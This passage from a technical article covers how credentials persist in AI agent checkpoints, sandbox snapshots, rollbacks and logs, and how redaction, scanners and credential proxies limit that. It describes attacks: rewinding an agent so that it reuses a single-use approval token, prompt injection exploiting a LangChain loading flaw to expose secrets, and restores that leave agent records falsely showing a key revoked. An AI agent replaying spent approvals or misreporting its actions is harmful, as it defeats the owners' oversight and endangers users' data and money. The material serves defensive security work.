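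The paper describes five systems in detail. LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, and E2B rents out cloud sandboxes. The researchers studied errors after a restore and did not look for credentials, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each system saves.

| System | When it saves | Where | How long by default | Likely place of a credential (inferred) |
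|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After each round of steps, once a developer turns saving on | A database such as SQLite or PostgreSQL | No limit | A message or another field of the state |
| CrewAI | When a task finishes, or at other events the developer chooses | JSON files or SQLite | No limit unless the developer sets one | An input, a task's output or an agent's memory |
| Cline | After each file edit or command | A separate Git repository | No limit | An untracked configuration file |
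| Hermes | Before file edits and destructive commands, once the user turns checkpoints on | A Git repository in the user's home folder | 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total; deletion after 7 days without use | A key file not named `.env` |
| E2B | When the developer's program asks for a snapshot | E2B's cloud | Until someone deletes it | The memory of a running process, or any file in the sandbox |

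### Credentials in saved conversations

Each LangGraph snapshot stores the whole accumulated state, including all the messages so far. Suppose the diagnostic script from the GitHub example prints the token in round 10 of a 50-round run. All 41 snapshots from rounds 10 to 50 would contain the token. A developer who removed it from the latest snapshot would still have 40 to clean.

The state can also contain values that the model never sees. A developer might put a database password in a state field so that a later step can connect. The password would not appear in the conversation, but every snapshot would include it until a step removed it. CrewAI's checkpoints cover an agent's configuration, inputs and runtime attributes, so a key that a developer passes as an input could end up in a JSON file unless CrewAI filters it out.

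Some coding agents save the conversation in their checkpoints together with the files. Tabnine's command-line coding agent stores the conversation history and the tool call it was about to run as JSON files on the user's machine. If that call is a database command containing a password, like the ones Claude Code saved in its permission rules, the checkpoint contains the password even if the command never runs.

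### Credentials in copies of project files

Developers often keep passwords and keys in a file named `.env` and tell Git to ignore it so that it stays out of shared repositories. An agent's checkpoints usually go into a shadow repository, a second Git repository that the agent keeps separate from the project's own. The project's ignore rules keep `.env` out of the shadow repository only if the agent applies them.

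According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, the agent's checkpoints "capture everything, including files not tracked by Git", and the page lists no exception for `.env`. Read literally, this means Cline copies the passwords in `.env` the first time it edits a file or runs a command, but it may have undocumented exclusions. Users can check by searching the shadow repository for a value they know is in `.env`.

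Roo Code, a coding agent derived from Cline, does exclude `.env` from checkpoints and follows the project's `.gitignore` rules. A separate list, `.rooignore`, names files that the AI may not open. By design, this list does not affect checkpointing, so Roo Code still saves a file that appears only in `.rooignore`. A user who hides a password file from the agent this way may have several copies of it in the checkpoints.

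Docker's agent copies the project's ignore rules into its shadow repository before each snapshot. The snapshots therefore leave out files the project ignores, but they can still capture a recently added key file that the rules don't cover.

Hermes uses a fixed list to exclude files from its checkpoints. In the June 2026 source code, Nous Research's *Checkpoint Manager*, the list covers log files and, under the heading "Secrets", `.env` and its variants. It has no entry for a private login key named `id_rsa` or a cloud service's `credentials.json`, so Hermes would copy either file if it were in the project folder and the user had turned checkpoints on.

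Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that checkpoints are now off by default because most users never restore one and the storage adds up. Earlier versions never deleted anything, and the store could grow without limit. The current limits depend on how people use the program:

- Hermes makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn of a conversation. A busy project could go through 20 in an afternoon, while a project with one checkpoint every five days would keep each of them for about 100 days.
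- The seven-day rule applies to projects that nobody has touched, not to individual checkpoints.
- The clean-up runs in the background while Hermes is in use. If someone stops running Hermes, their last checkpoints stay on the disk.
- When Hermes drops a checkpoint, the data remains in the repository until the next clean-up, which runs at most once a day by default.

### Credentials in saved memory

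A sandbox snapshot contains the files and the memory, so it can hold credentials that no program ever wrote to disk. Unni (2026), in *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes*, describes how engineers at the company Cortex built a snapshot system. The company's agents spent most of their time waiting for people, and each waiting sandbox took up memory on an expensive machine. The engineers therefore save an idle sandbox, shut it down and restore it when the user returns.

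The sandboxes run on Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines. Firecracker writes the state of the processor and devices to one file and the sandbox's entire memory to another. A snapshot that also included the disk could take up 144 gigabytes for a sandbox with 16 gigabytes of memory and 128 gigabytes of disk. To save space, Cortex cuts memory into 512-kilobyte pieces and stores identical pieces only once, so for each session it needs to store only the pieces that differ from the original image.

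If a harness in the sandbox has GITHUB_TOKEN in its environment, the token is in one of those pieces. The operating system checks who may read another process's memory on the running machine, but it can't stop someone from searching a saved memory file for the opening characters of a GitHub token. The file also includes memory that programs have freed but nothing has yet overwritten, where Chow and colleagues found stray copies of passwords.

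Cortex never alters a stored piece, so even if the harness discards the token and the system takes another snapshot, the old piece with the token remains in storage for as long as Cortex keeps the earlier snapshot. Memory can also outlast a conversation without any snapshot. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) reports that on Amazon's agent runtime, a session that nobody closes keeps its virtual machine for another 15 minutes by default.

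### Many sandboxes from one snapshot

One snapshot can start any number of sandboxes. Companies reuse snapshots to save startup time, because the programs in a restored sandbox are already running. Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs service, for example, builds an image, starts the customer's application, takes a Firecracker snapshot and starts every later virtual machine from it.

AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that if an application generates a secret during the build, every machine started from the snapshot has the same secret. For example, an application that creates a random signing key at startup would normally create 1,000 keys over 1,000 starts. With a snapshot, it starts only once, during the build, so 1,000 sandboxes share one key even though the code has not changed.

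Sharing changes the risk in a way that is easy to calculate. If each sandbox independently has a probability $p$ of leaking its key, the probability that at least one of $N$ sandboxes does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each of 1,000 sandboxes independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking its key, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Sharing a key doesn't change the number of leaks. But a leaked shared key affects all 1,000 sandboxes instead of one, and the owner can't revoke it for the compromised sandbox alone.

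AWS advises customers to generate secrets after each machine starts, and provides a hook that runs code at that point to replace any that came from the snapshot. The new secrets must also differ between machines. A program that generates random numbers from a starting value in its own memory has the same starting value in every copy, so two sandboxes could generate the same key. AWS recommends random number generators that take their input from the operating system, and supplies a patched version of the OpenSSL encryption library for use with snapshots.

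### Credentials that a rollback restores or forgets

Restoring a workspace checkpoint can bring back a deleted credential. If a developer asks Hermes to delete a hardcoded token from `config.py`, Hermes first saves a checkpoint that still contains the token. If the developer later rolls back to that checkpoint, the token returns to the file, and the next commit may put it in the project's history.

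By default, a Hermes rollback skips files that the user has edited by hand since Hermes last wrote them, according to Nous Research. This would preserve the edit if the developer had deleted the token personally, but Hermes deleted it, so the file still matches what Hermes last wrote and the rollback replaces the file.

A developer might instead roll back to remove a token that the agent has just written to a file. But Hermes saves the current state before every rollback so that the user can undo it, and that saved state includes the token.

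Checkpoints in Replit, an online programming service, include connected databases as well as project files and the AI conversation, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. If an application keeps its users' login sessions in the database, restoring an old version of it could bring back sessions that users had ended.

A rollback can also make an agent lose track of a credential that still works. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is replacing a cloud key. The cloud service creates the new key, but the agent crashes before recording it. After the restore, the agent has no record of its request, so it asks again and uses the second key from then on. The first key remains active, and the agent lacks the identifier it would need to revoke it. If the first key has no expiry date, any stray copy of it stays usable indefinitely.

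Recording an action before taking it, rather than after, does not solve the problem. The researchers built 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message, or created or changed a resource, and made each one fail between the two steps. When the workflow acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 of 96 cases, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Skipping can be worse for credentials. If an agent records "old key revoked" and crashes before revoking the key, it will not revoke it after the restore, and its records will show that it did.

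Those rates apply to failures that the researchers caused at the worst possible moment. In a broader test, they ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and checked what had gone wrong. In 40 of the 1,735 runs (2.3%), a lasting outside effect was missing from the agent's records. Most of the tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments, so an agent that manages cloud accounts would probably have this problem more often.

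In 67.2% of the runs, some state outside the checkpoint no longer matched it after the restore, and in 67.7% the agent did something different the second time. The paper calls these security failures, but it counts any state as security-relevant if changing it could alter the outcome of the task, so many of them may be ordinary errors that no attacker could use. However, the researchers built attacks for a sample of 30 confirmed failures, using a malicious add-on, and all 30 worked.

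Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested CrewAI 1.15.2 and found that restored runs repeated completed steps that had outside effects, although CrewAI's documentation promises that a restored run will not repeat completed work. If one of those steps creates an access key, a restore could create another.

### Approvals that work twice

Some credentials are supposed to work only once. For example, a manager might approve a single deletion, and the approval service gives the agent a token that authorises it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such a token when someone restores the agent to an earlier point. They used Claude Code's rewind feature with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and simulated the outside services.

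The attacker in their scenario is an employee who is allowed to use the agent:

1. A customer, Alice, asks the company to delete her data, and a manager approves the request. The agent receives a single-use token.
2. The agent deletes Alice's data, which uses up the token.
3. The employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval. The token is back in the agent's context, with no record that the agent has used it.
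4. The employee tells the agent to delete the data of another customer, Bob, and the agent presents the same token.

Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of server. One checked only the token's cryptographic signature, which proves that the approval service issued it, and accepted the reused token in both trials. The other kept a record of used tokens and refused every attempt.

Two trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result hardly depends on one. The token's signature remains valid after use, so a server that checks only the signature will accept the token again. The rewind is not strictly necessary, since the employee could have copied the token from a transcript and resent it without the agent. Rewinding makes the attack easier because the agent has the token ready to use and nothing in its context shows that the approval has already been used.

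In this scenario, the server could also have stopped the attack by requiring tokens that name the customer. A token for deleting Alice's data would then have failed on Bob's data, even if the server kept no record of the token's use. The server would still have accepted the token for a second deletion of Alice's data.

The same experiment tested payments. A bank recognised repeated requests by their reference number, but after a restore the model generated a new number, so the bank treated the repeated transfer as a new one. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. Many services use reference numbers to make retries safe, which works only if the caller sends the same number again.

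The paper is named after its proposed defence, a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the record. If the new call had the same purpose as an old one, the agent would receive the old result. If the purpose had changed, the program would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch. The program would also warn the agent before a call reused a spent credential. Zheng and colleagues have not implemented any of this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attacker.

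An approval can also take effect several times even when no language model is involved. Khan paused a run until someone approved an action, then had several processes resume it at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action. Two processes on separate machines duplicated it in all ten attempts. When processes resumed the run one after another, the approval worked only once. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before any step runs. In tests of the repair, one process went ahead and the database rejected the others, even when the processes ran on two machines.

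Recording that an approval has been used protects it only if that record is never restored to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues tokens. According to the report's title, a single-use token used to create a snapshot reappeared in the restored database, and nobody could revoke it. The snapshot probably copied the database before Vault had recorded the token as used. This is one user's report, but the same thing could happen to any server that keeps its list of used tokens in a database and restores that database from a backup. After such a restore, the safest course is to cancel every token issued before it, if the server allows that.

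### A flaw in loading saved data

Loading saved state can also expose credentials that were never in it. In December 2025, developers fixed a flaw of this kind in langchain-core, the core package of LangChain, the agent framework from the company behind LangGraph. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

When LangChain saves one of its own objects, it adds a marker so that it can rebuild the object later. One kind of marked object is a reference to a secret. The reference contains the name of an environment variable, and LangChain fills in the variable's value when it loads the data. The functions that saved data did not check whether ordinary text or outside data already contained the marker, so an attacker could submit data that looked like a reference, and LangChain would treat it as a real one when loading it.

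Kodem, a security company, points out that the flaw affected applications that loaded only data they had saved themselves. An attacker could use prompt injection to influence certain fields of a model's response. When the application saved the response and later loaded it, the loaded copy would contain the value of an environment variable, such as an API key. To obtain the key, the attacker would need to see that copy, perhaps in a reply or a log. The flaw affected only checkpoint stores that used these functions.

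LangChain fixed the problem in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, and Upwind's *CVE-2025-68664* lists the changes. LangChain now distinguishes outside data from its own markers when saving, and by default it rebuilds only a restricted set of objects. It now loads secrets from environment variables only if a developer turns that option on. Checkpoints saved before the update may still contain a planted reference, so developers should keep the option off when loading them. LangChain's JavaScript package had a similar flaw, which exposed environment secrets when the equivalent option was on, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025).

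### Keeping working credentials out of checkpoints

LangChain's references were a sensible idea despite the flaw. If the state contains only the name GITHUB_TOKEN, and the program looks up the value at each use, a stolen framework checkpoint contains no token. The program should accept only names from a fixed list, so that someone who can alter the state can't make it load any other secret. References don't help when a tool prints the token into the conversation, or when a sandbox snapshot captures the memory of a program that has just looked it up.

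*What a Snapshot Stores*, from TanStack, which makes software tools for developers, explains that TanStack's snapshots of sandbox files leave out `.env` files by default. It also explains that, in the files it does save, the program replaces the secret values it knows about with zero bytes before computing each file's hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. The order matters for weak passwords, because someone with the original file's hash could test guesses against it.

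This method can remove only values that the program knows. It would probably miss a new token that an agent receives by logging in to a service during a task, or a key that a script stores in Base64. Developers can also turn off part of the protection by accident. If they supply their own exclusion list, it replaces the default one, and `.env` files enter the snapshot unless the new list includes them.

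Encryption protects everything in a checkpoint, including secrets that nobody recognised. How much it helps depends on who holds the key.

| Where the decryption key is | Who can still read the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| With the storage provider, which decrypts files for authorised requests | Anyone with a stolen storage key, like the one for Cursor's bucket |
| In an environment variable of the application | Anyone who takes over the application, and any tool process that inherits the variable |
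| In a separate service that releases it for each restore | Anyone who can persuade that service to approve a restore |
| In the memory that the snapshot saves | Anyone who obtains another, unencrypted copy of that memory |

LangGraph's built-in encryption reads its key from an environment variable by default. The encryption protects the data in a stolen copy of the database, but an agent that can print its environment variables can expose the key.

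Encryption also makes deletion easier. If each session has its own key and someone destroys it at time $k$, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. In the notation of the exposure window, the interval for each encrypted copy $i$ then ends at

$$\min(d_i,\; k,\; T)$$

so one deletion can do the work of many. Separate keys conflict with the storage savings that Unni describes, because identical pieces of memory no longer look identical after encryption with different keys. A company could avoid most of the cost by leaving the common starting image under one key and encrypting only each session's own pieces separately, provided that the image contains no secrets.

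Retention limits are simpler to apply. If a GitHub token valid for 90 days enters a LangGraph checkpoint on day 10, the checkpoint holds a usable copy until day 90 unless it is deleted sooner. A developer who deletes checkpoints after seven days removes that copy on day 17, and loses nothing if they never resume runs after a week. Cortex can't set such a short limit because its users expect to return to a session months later.

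For long-lived snapshots, it is better to invalidate the credentials inside them. After taking a snapshot, the operator gives the running sandbox a new credential and revokes the old one. Each sandbox that starts from the snapshot then requests its own credential, which the operator can revoke without affecting the others. If credentials expire within minutes, revocation is usually unnecessary. However, many programs read a key once at startup and keep it in memory, so after a restore they will keep sending the invalid key until something tells them to load the new one.

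## Removing secrets from logs before they are stored

Short retention periods and replacement keys limit the damage once a secret has reached a checkpoint. Redaction is meant to act earlier, by finding secrets in text and replacing them before any software stores or sends the text. Like the surveys of public files, it depends on distinguishing secrets from ordinary text.

### Four ways to recognise a secret

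Suppose a tool prints this made-up line during an agent's session:

`commit=4f9a2c71e8b30d56a9f27c4e1b80d35f6e29ac74 token=ghp_q7Tz2LmX9vKc4RbN8sWj3HfY6pDg5UaE1oZk db_password=bluebird7 auth="Basic ZGVwbG95OmJsdWViaXJkNw=="`

The string after `commit=` is a harmless hash that identifies one version of the project's code. The user pasted the GitHub token into the chat earlier. The harness's configuration contains the database password, `bluebird7`. The text after `Basic` is `deploy:bluebird7` encoded in Base64, and many web services accept a username and password in this form.

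Most scanners start with a list of known key formats. GitHub's personal tokens consist of `ghp_` followed by 36 letters and digits, so a single rule finds them. A password has no such format, and neither does its Base64 copy.

An entropy test measures how random a string looks. If character $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

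If the test flags strings of at least 20 characters that score above 3.5, it finds the token (5.22) and the Base64 text (4.17), but it also flags the commit hash (3.97). A threshold of 4 would avoid flagging such hashes, which use only 16 different characters and so can't score higher than 4, but it would also miss every key written in those characters. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox et al., 2023) found many commit hashes among the false alarms. In one of its examples, a random-looking string and "ThisIsAReallyLongString" both scored about 4.1.

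Exact matching searches logs for the values of secrets the system already holds. It finds `bluebird7`, which is too short and ordinary for the other two methods to detect, and does not flag the hash. It misses the pasted token, which is not on its list of known secrets, and the Base64 copy, whose characters differ from those of the original secret.

A classifier is a model trained to label secrets using the words around them. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one small enough to run on a laptop. On synthetic sentences, it found 71% of secrets when a description such as "my password is" came just before the secret, 42% when the description came after it, and 36% when there was none. It can also miss new key formats and redact harmless hashes, according to the model card. The last column of the table is a guess based on these results.

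| Part of the line | Known formats | Entropy test | Exact matching | Classifier (likely result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit hash (harmless) | Ignored | Flagged by mistake | Ignored | Usually ignored |
| GitHub token | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| Database password | Missed | Missed | Found | Found, thanks to its label |
| Base64 copy of the password | Missed | Found | Missed | Uncertain |

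Using several methods together finds more secrets, but it also combines their false alarms. Most of the methods can still miss a secret that is split up, even though anyone who reads the log can join the pieces. If a program prints a 40-character token in four equal pieces on separate lines, no piece matches the format or the full value, and each is too short for the entropy test.

Scanners can miss a key in a known format because of the character next to it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, ran three scanners on generated keys placed in different surroundings. Gitleaks 8.21.2 missed six of the nine key types it normally detects, including Amazon and npm keys, when the key was followed by a closing bracket, a comma or an ampersand. Its rules for those types accept only certain characters after a key, such as a space or a quotation mark. Ampersands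 are common in logged web addresses, where they separate a key from the next parameter.

### Where to redact

The same detector prevents different copies depending on where it runs.

| Where redaction happens | Copies it prevents | Copies it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output, before it enters the context | Context, transcript, conversation checkpoints, traces, and the provider's stored request and KV cache | The tool's own memory and files; anything the user types |
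| Prompt, before it leaves the machine | The provider's stored request and KV cache; copies at routers and resellers | The harness's memory, local transcript and checkpoints |
| Trace, before the software writes it | The trace and later copies of it | The context, the provider's copies and any separate transcript |
| Stored data, afterwards | Copies that someone makes from the cleaned version | Older backups, the provider's copies and anything already stolen |

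The first row applies only if the harness redacts the output before writing its transcript. Nobody had redacted the credentials in Cursor's stolen traces at any of these points.

Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, prefer to redact inside the harness. A gateway, which forwards requests from several programs to model providers, can serve as a final safeguard without changes to each program. But network proxies generally see only the finished request, so they can't easily restore a value when a local tool needs it. In Xia and Park's example of why tool output needs checking, an agent listed a machine's running programs, and one program's command line contained an Azure key as a fallback value. The user had not typed the key into the chat, and a scanner that looks only for simple assignments like `api_key=...` could miss it.

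Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on its own website, argues that software should redact secrets when it first captures data, because a later scan finds a secret only after it has reached the disk. Foma reports that Hermes now removes login headers before writing its dumps of failed requests, but that older dumps remain unchanged.

Coding agents increasingly let other companies' scanners run at fixed points in a session, through commands called hooks. GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* describes how its scanner, ggshield, uses them. With nearly every agent, ggshield can block a prompt that contains a secret, and a command or file read that would expose one. It also checks tool output, but removing secrets from that output is harder because most agents don't let a hook replace it.

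In the GitHub example, the prompt and the command contain no secret, and the token first appears in the script's output. Claude Code lets ggshield withhold the output of shell commands and file reads, which would stop this leak. For MCP and other tools, ggshield only notifies the user. Sonar, which makes code-checking software, has a hook for OpenAI's Codex that redacts secrets in tool output, or replaces the whole output if it can't redact them.

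False alarms can undo this protection. Until November 2026, ggshield also interrupted agents over keys that no longer worked. GitGuardian's *Invalid secrets no longer block your developers and AI coding agents* (2026) explains that developers turn the hooks off if this happens a few times a day. The scanner now ignores a key once the issuing service has confirmed that it is invalid. This is sensible, since such a key can no longer be used. But ggshield scans through GitGuardian's API, as Basak and colleagues noted in 2023, so another company also handles the text.

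### Measured precision and recall

A detector's precision is the share of its alerts that are real secrets, so a redactor with low precision removes harmless text. Recall is the share of real secrets that the detector finds, and those it misses stay in the log.

Basak and colleagues ran nine tools on 818 public code repositories containing 15,084 labelled secrets. No tool did well on both precision and recall. Gitleaks found 88% of the distinct secrets, but more than half of its alerts were false. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the distinct secrets. These recall figures are probably too high, because the benchmark drew its candidates from matches to 761 search patterns, so a secret that matched none of them could not count as missed.

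The newest benchmark, *SecretSifter* (November 2026), tested scanners on 198 real credentials from live websites. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports a similar test from September with 194 credentials. The table also includes OpenAI's classifier, which de Bourcy and colleagues tested on CredData, a collection of code containing real and false credentials.

| Detector | Test | Precision | Recall |
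|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Code repositories, Basak and colleagues | 46% | 88% |
| TruffleHog | Code repositories, Basak and colleagues | 6% | 52% |
| TruffleHog | 194 web credentials, *Secrets That Survive Everything* | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretSifter | 194 web credentials, *Secrets That Survive Everything* | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| Titus | 198 web credentials, *SecretSifter* | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| SecretFinder | 198 web credentials, *SecretSifter* | 4.3% | 31.8% |
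| Nuclei | 198 web credentials, *SecretSifter* | 100% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | CredData, de Bourcy and colleagues | 75.0% | 96.5% |

The classifier's scores are based on individual text tokens, not whole secrets. When the classifier had to mark the exact start and end of each secret, its combined score for precision and recall fell from 84% to 62%. A few characters of some secrets it found may therefore have remained readable.

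These tests do not give a ranking of the tools. TruffleHog's precision rose from 6% in one test to 90% in another, but the two tests used different material and software versions from different years. Mishra found that TruffleHog detected 67% of credentials when each was alone in a file, but all of them when a file contained several. Outsiders cannot repeat the November test because the credentials are real and the researchers can't share them.

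*Secrets That Survive Everything* also reports 84.7% precision and 85.6% recall for Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model. But the model helped compile the list of correct answers, which probably raised its scores.

Code and web pages are poor substitutes for agent transcripts as test data, because transcripts mix conversation, commands, error messages and file contents. No published study appears to have measured precision and recall on real agent transcripts. The closest is Xia and Park's test, which used 200 synthetic agent sessions with 852 planted credentials. A conventional redactor, which replaced recognised values with labels, let through 23.5% of the credentials, including all 200 that the researchers had split into pieces. Xia and Park's own system, SlotGuard, which tracks related values across a session, let none through. They also designed the test cases, so this result may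 not carry over to ordinary sessions, and they name real traces as the next thing to test.

### What logging systems do by default

Monitoring software doesn't have to redact messages it never records. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the widely used open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, recommends that tools leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. They also record the arguments and results of tool calls only if developers opt in. Developers who want the content can store it separately under stricter access rules, or attach a function that changes messages before the software records them.

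The conventions are still in development and have moved to their own repository. Content capture remained opt-in after the move, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems. This default no longer protects credentials once a developer turns on content capture to investigate a fault, because a recorded tool result can include a printed token.

LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product for agents, records inputs and outputs unless a developer turns this off. LangChain's *Prevent logging of sensitive data in traces* describes several ways to limit what LangSmith receives, including hiding inputs and outputs completely or masking them by rule. Developers can supply patterns or write their own redaction function, which runs before the trace leaves their system. According to LangChain, the redactor searches only ten levels of nested data by default, so a token nested deeper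 in a tool result could get through unless the developer raises the limit.

GitHub Actions, which runs build workflows, redacts secrets by matching both exact values and known formats. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that the runner automatically redacts any stored secret that the job uses. A job can also register other values for redaction with the `add-mask` command. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists the formats, such as npm tokens and database connection strings, that the service redacts even when the value isn't stored as a secret.

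The same reference advises against storing structured data as a single secret. The monitoring company Datadog warns that if a developer stores several passwords together and a workflow extracts one, GitHub's masking may not recognise the extracted string. Encoding a secret can have the same effect. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* says that the company's build software does not mask Base64 output and calls masking a "secondary, best-effort defense". The tj-actions attackers exploited this weakness by encoding stolen secrets twice. If a secret reaches a log unredacted, GitHub advises developers to delete the log and replace the secret.

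### Missed secrets and missing data

The main objection to redaction is that it has to find every secret, because an attacker may need only one. If a detector has 88% recall and its misses are independent, it has about a 72% chance of missing at least one of ten secrets. In practice, misses tend to cluster. In Mishra's comparison of three scanners, each scanner detected either every sample of a given key type or none. A scanner may therefore catch every key at a company that uses only well-known formats, but miss every key at a company that invents its own format.

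Redaction can also remove information that the agent needs. If a redactor hides the commit hash in the made-up line, the agent can't use that line to find the version it has to restore. Xia and Park tested four models on 200 tasks, once with the original text and once with generic labels in place of sensitive values. Every model succeeded on at least 93.5% of the tasks with the original text, but on only 2.5% with the labels. The labels replaced file paths as well as credentials, and the missing paths may have caused much of the drop.

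SlotGuard avoided most of the loss by giving the model a synthetic value in the same format as each secret and restoring the real one when a local tool needed it. In a separate 12-task test, a small model completed 10 tasks with the full system and 6 without the same-format values. Redacting only the trace avoids the problem for the running agent, but if someone later resumes a session from the redacted trace, the session will lack the removed values.

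These are good reasons to keep credentials out of the agent's reach where possible, as Kenney and colleagues recommend. But credential injection works only for credentials that someone has set up in advance. It cannot stop a user from pasting a key into the chat. GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* lists this as a common way for keys to be exposed, along with files and commands that contain them. Injection also cannot hide a new key that a service returns when the agent creates an account.

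Exact matching can help catch keys that a service returns, even if their format is unfamiliar. When a response has an `access_token` field, the harness could add its value to the redaction list before passing the response to the model, much as `add-mask` does for build logs. The harness would then catch later plain copies of the key, and could catch Base64 copies if it also registered the encoded form.

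## Supplying credentials only at the moment of use

With credential injection, the agent holds at most a placeholder, a string that stands in for the real credential but grants no access itself. Redaction, by contrast, requires finding the credential in text that already contains it. Older methods remain common, however. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, found that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices.

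### Five ways to supply a credential

The simplest way to supply a secret is to put it in an environment variable when the agent starts. HashiCorp's Vault Agent, which predates AI agents, can start any program with secrets from the Vault secrets store in its environment. The token in the GitHub example started out in an environment variable and ended up in the transcript.

Vault Agent can also write secrets to a file by filling in a template (HashiCorp, *What is Vault Agent?*). Child processes don't inherit the file automatically, and an operator can change its contents while programs are running. But if a script run by the AI agent has to read the file, the AI agent can usually read it too, and might print it while looking for a configuration error. Such files also tend to accumulate. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes how a healthcare deployment secured its agents, reports an audit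 that found credentials in shell start-up files, in `.env` files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

A third method is to fetch the secret from a secrets manager just before using it. This shortens its time in memory, but the agent needs a login for the secrets manager, which may give access to other secrets. The token may never enter the context if a script fetches it and uses it internally, but if the model fetches it through a tool call, it comes back as a tool result and enters the transcript. Infisical offers an MCP server through which a model can read secrets this way, as well as products that keep secrets away from the agent.

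With a credential proxy, the agent's own processes no longer handle the real secret. They build the request, and the proxy adds the secret before forwarding the request.

A broker goes further and makes the whole call for the agent. In the *CapSeal* prototype (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the agent asks a local broker to send an HTTP request that fits a fixed schema or to perform a remote-login action over SSH. In *AgenticOS* (2026), agents cannot build network traffic themselves. They call functions such as `FetchJSON` and `SendMessage`, and a gateway that holds the keys builds and sends the traffic. A broker can check a request more closely than a proxy can because it receives named arguments instead of arbitrary traffic. However, someone has to write a function for everything the agent may do, and existing command-line programs that open their own connections will not work without changes.

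| Design | What the agent's side holds | What a thief gets from a stray copy |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The real secret, from launch until the process ends | The secret |
| Mounted file | The real secret, until someone removes the file | The secret |
| Fetch on demand | A login for the secrets manager, and the real secret during use | The secret, or everything the login opens |
| Credential proxy | A placeholder, often with a token for the proxy | Nothing that works away from the proxy |
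| Broker | Permission to call certain functions | Nothing that works away from the broker |

### One request through a proxy

Suppose the developer in the GitHub example now keeps the token in a password manager and starts the coding agent through fnox, an open-source program for managing secrets. fnox's *Credential proxy* gives a sample rule that allows the GitHub token only in the `Authorization` header of GET, POST or PATCH requests to GitHub's API, and only for repositories under one account.

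Before the agent starts, fnox blocks other processes from reading its own memory and fetches the token from the password manager. It then starts a proxy on the same machine and creates a temporary certificate authority. Programs verify a website's identity by checking that an authority they trust has signed its certificate. The agent starts with a placeholder in the GITHUB_TOKEN environment variable and the proxy's address in another. The variables that common programs check for trusted authorities contain the location of the temporary authority's certificate.

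When the agent runs the diagnostic script, the request passes through these steps:

1. The script builds a request containing the placeholder and asks the proxy to connect it to `api.github.com`.
2. Without interception, the script would now set up an encrypted connection with GitHub that the proxy could not read. Instead, the proxy presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, signed by the temporary authority. The script accepts it, so the encrypted connection ends at the proxy.
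3. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to GitHub, and verifies GitHub's real certificate.
4. It compares the host, method, path and header of the decrypted request with the rule.
5. If they all match, it replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. When GitHub responds, the proxy replaces any copy of the real token in the response with the placeholder and returns the response to the script.

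The script sends this header:

`Authorization: Bearer placeholder-5d81c2`

GitHub receives this one (the token is the made-up one from the redaction example):

`Authorization: Bearer ghp_q7Tz2LmX9vKc4RbN8sWj3HfY6pDg5UaE1oZk`

If the script prints its complete request, as before, it prints the first header. The table shows what each copy would then contain.

| Copy | Contents | Real token? |
|---|---|---|
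| Transcript, and the model provider's stored request | The placeholder and GitHub's response | No |
| Dump of the harness's memory | The placeholder, the proxy's address and password, the response | No |
| Snapshot of a sandbox with the proxy outside it | The same, and the temporary authority's certificate | No |
| Snapshot of a whole machine with the proxy on it | All of the above, and the proxy's memory | Yes |

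In the earlier example, the cloud backup that kept a working token for 80 days would therefore contain only a placeholder. But the last row matters for anyone who runs fnox on a cloud machine and takes snapshots of that machine.

*Credential proxy*, a tutorial from ZenML, which makes software for running agents, lets readers check that the credential is kept separate from the agent. It starts the agent's worker, a proxy and a mock wiki in separate containers. The worker requests a page without a token, the proxy adds an `Authorization` header and logs that it did so, and the wiki returns the page. A reader who searches the environments of the worker and the proxy will find the wiki token only in the proxy's.

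The certificate step is unnecessary if the agent is set up to send its requests directly to the proxy. In the healthcare deployment, each agent calls a helper container at a local address as if it were the model provider, and the helper adds the key and makes the real request. *Caging the Agents* notes that the helper can also limit the destination, size and rate of requests. This works only with programs that let the developer change the address of the service they call.

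### Tokens that work only at the proxy

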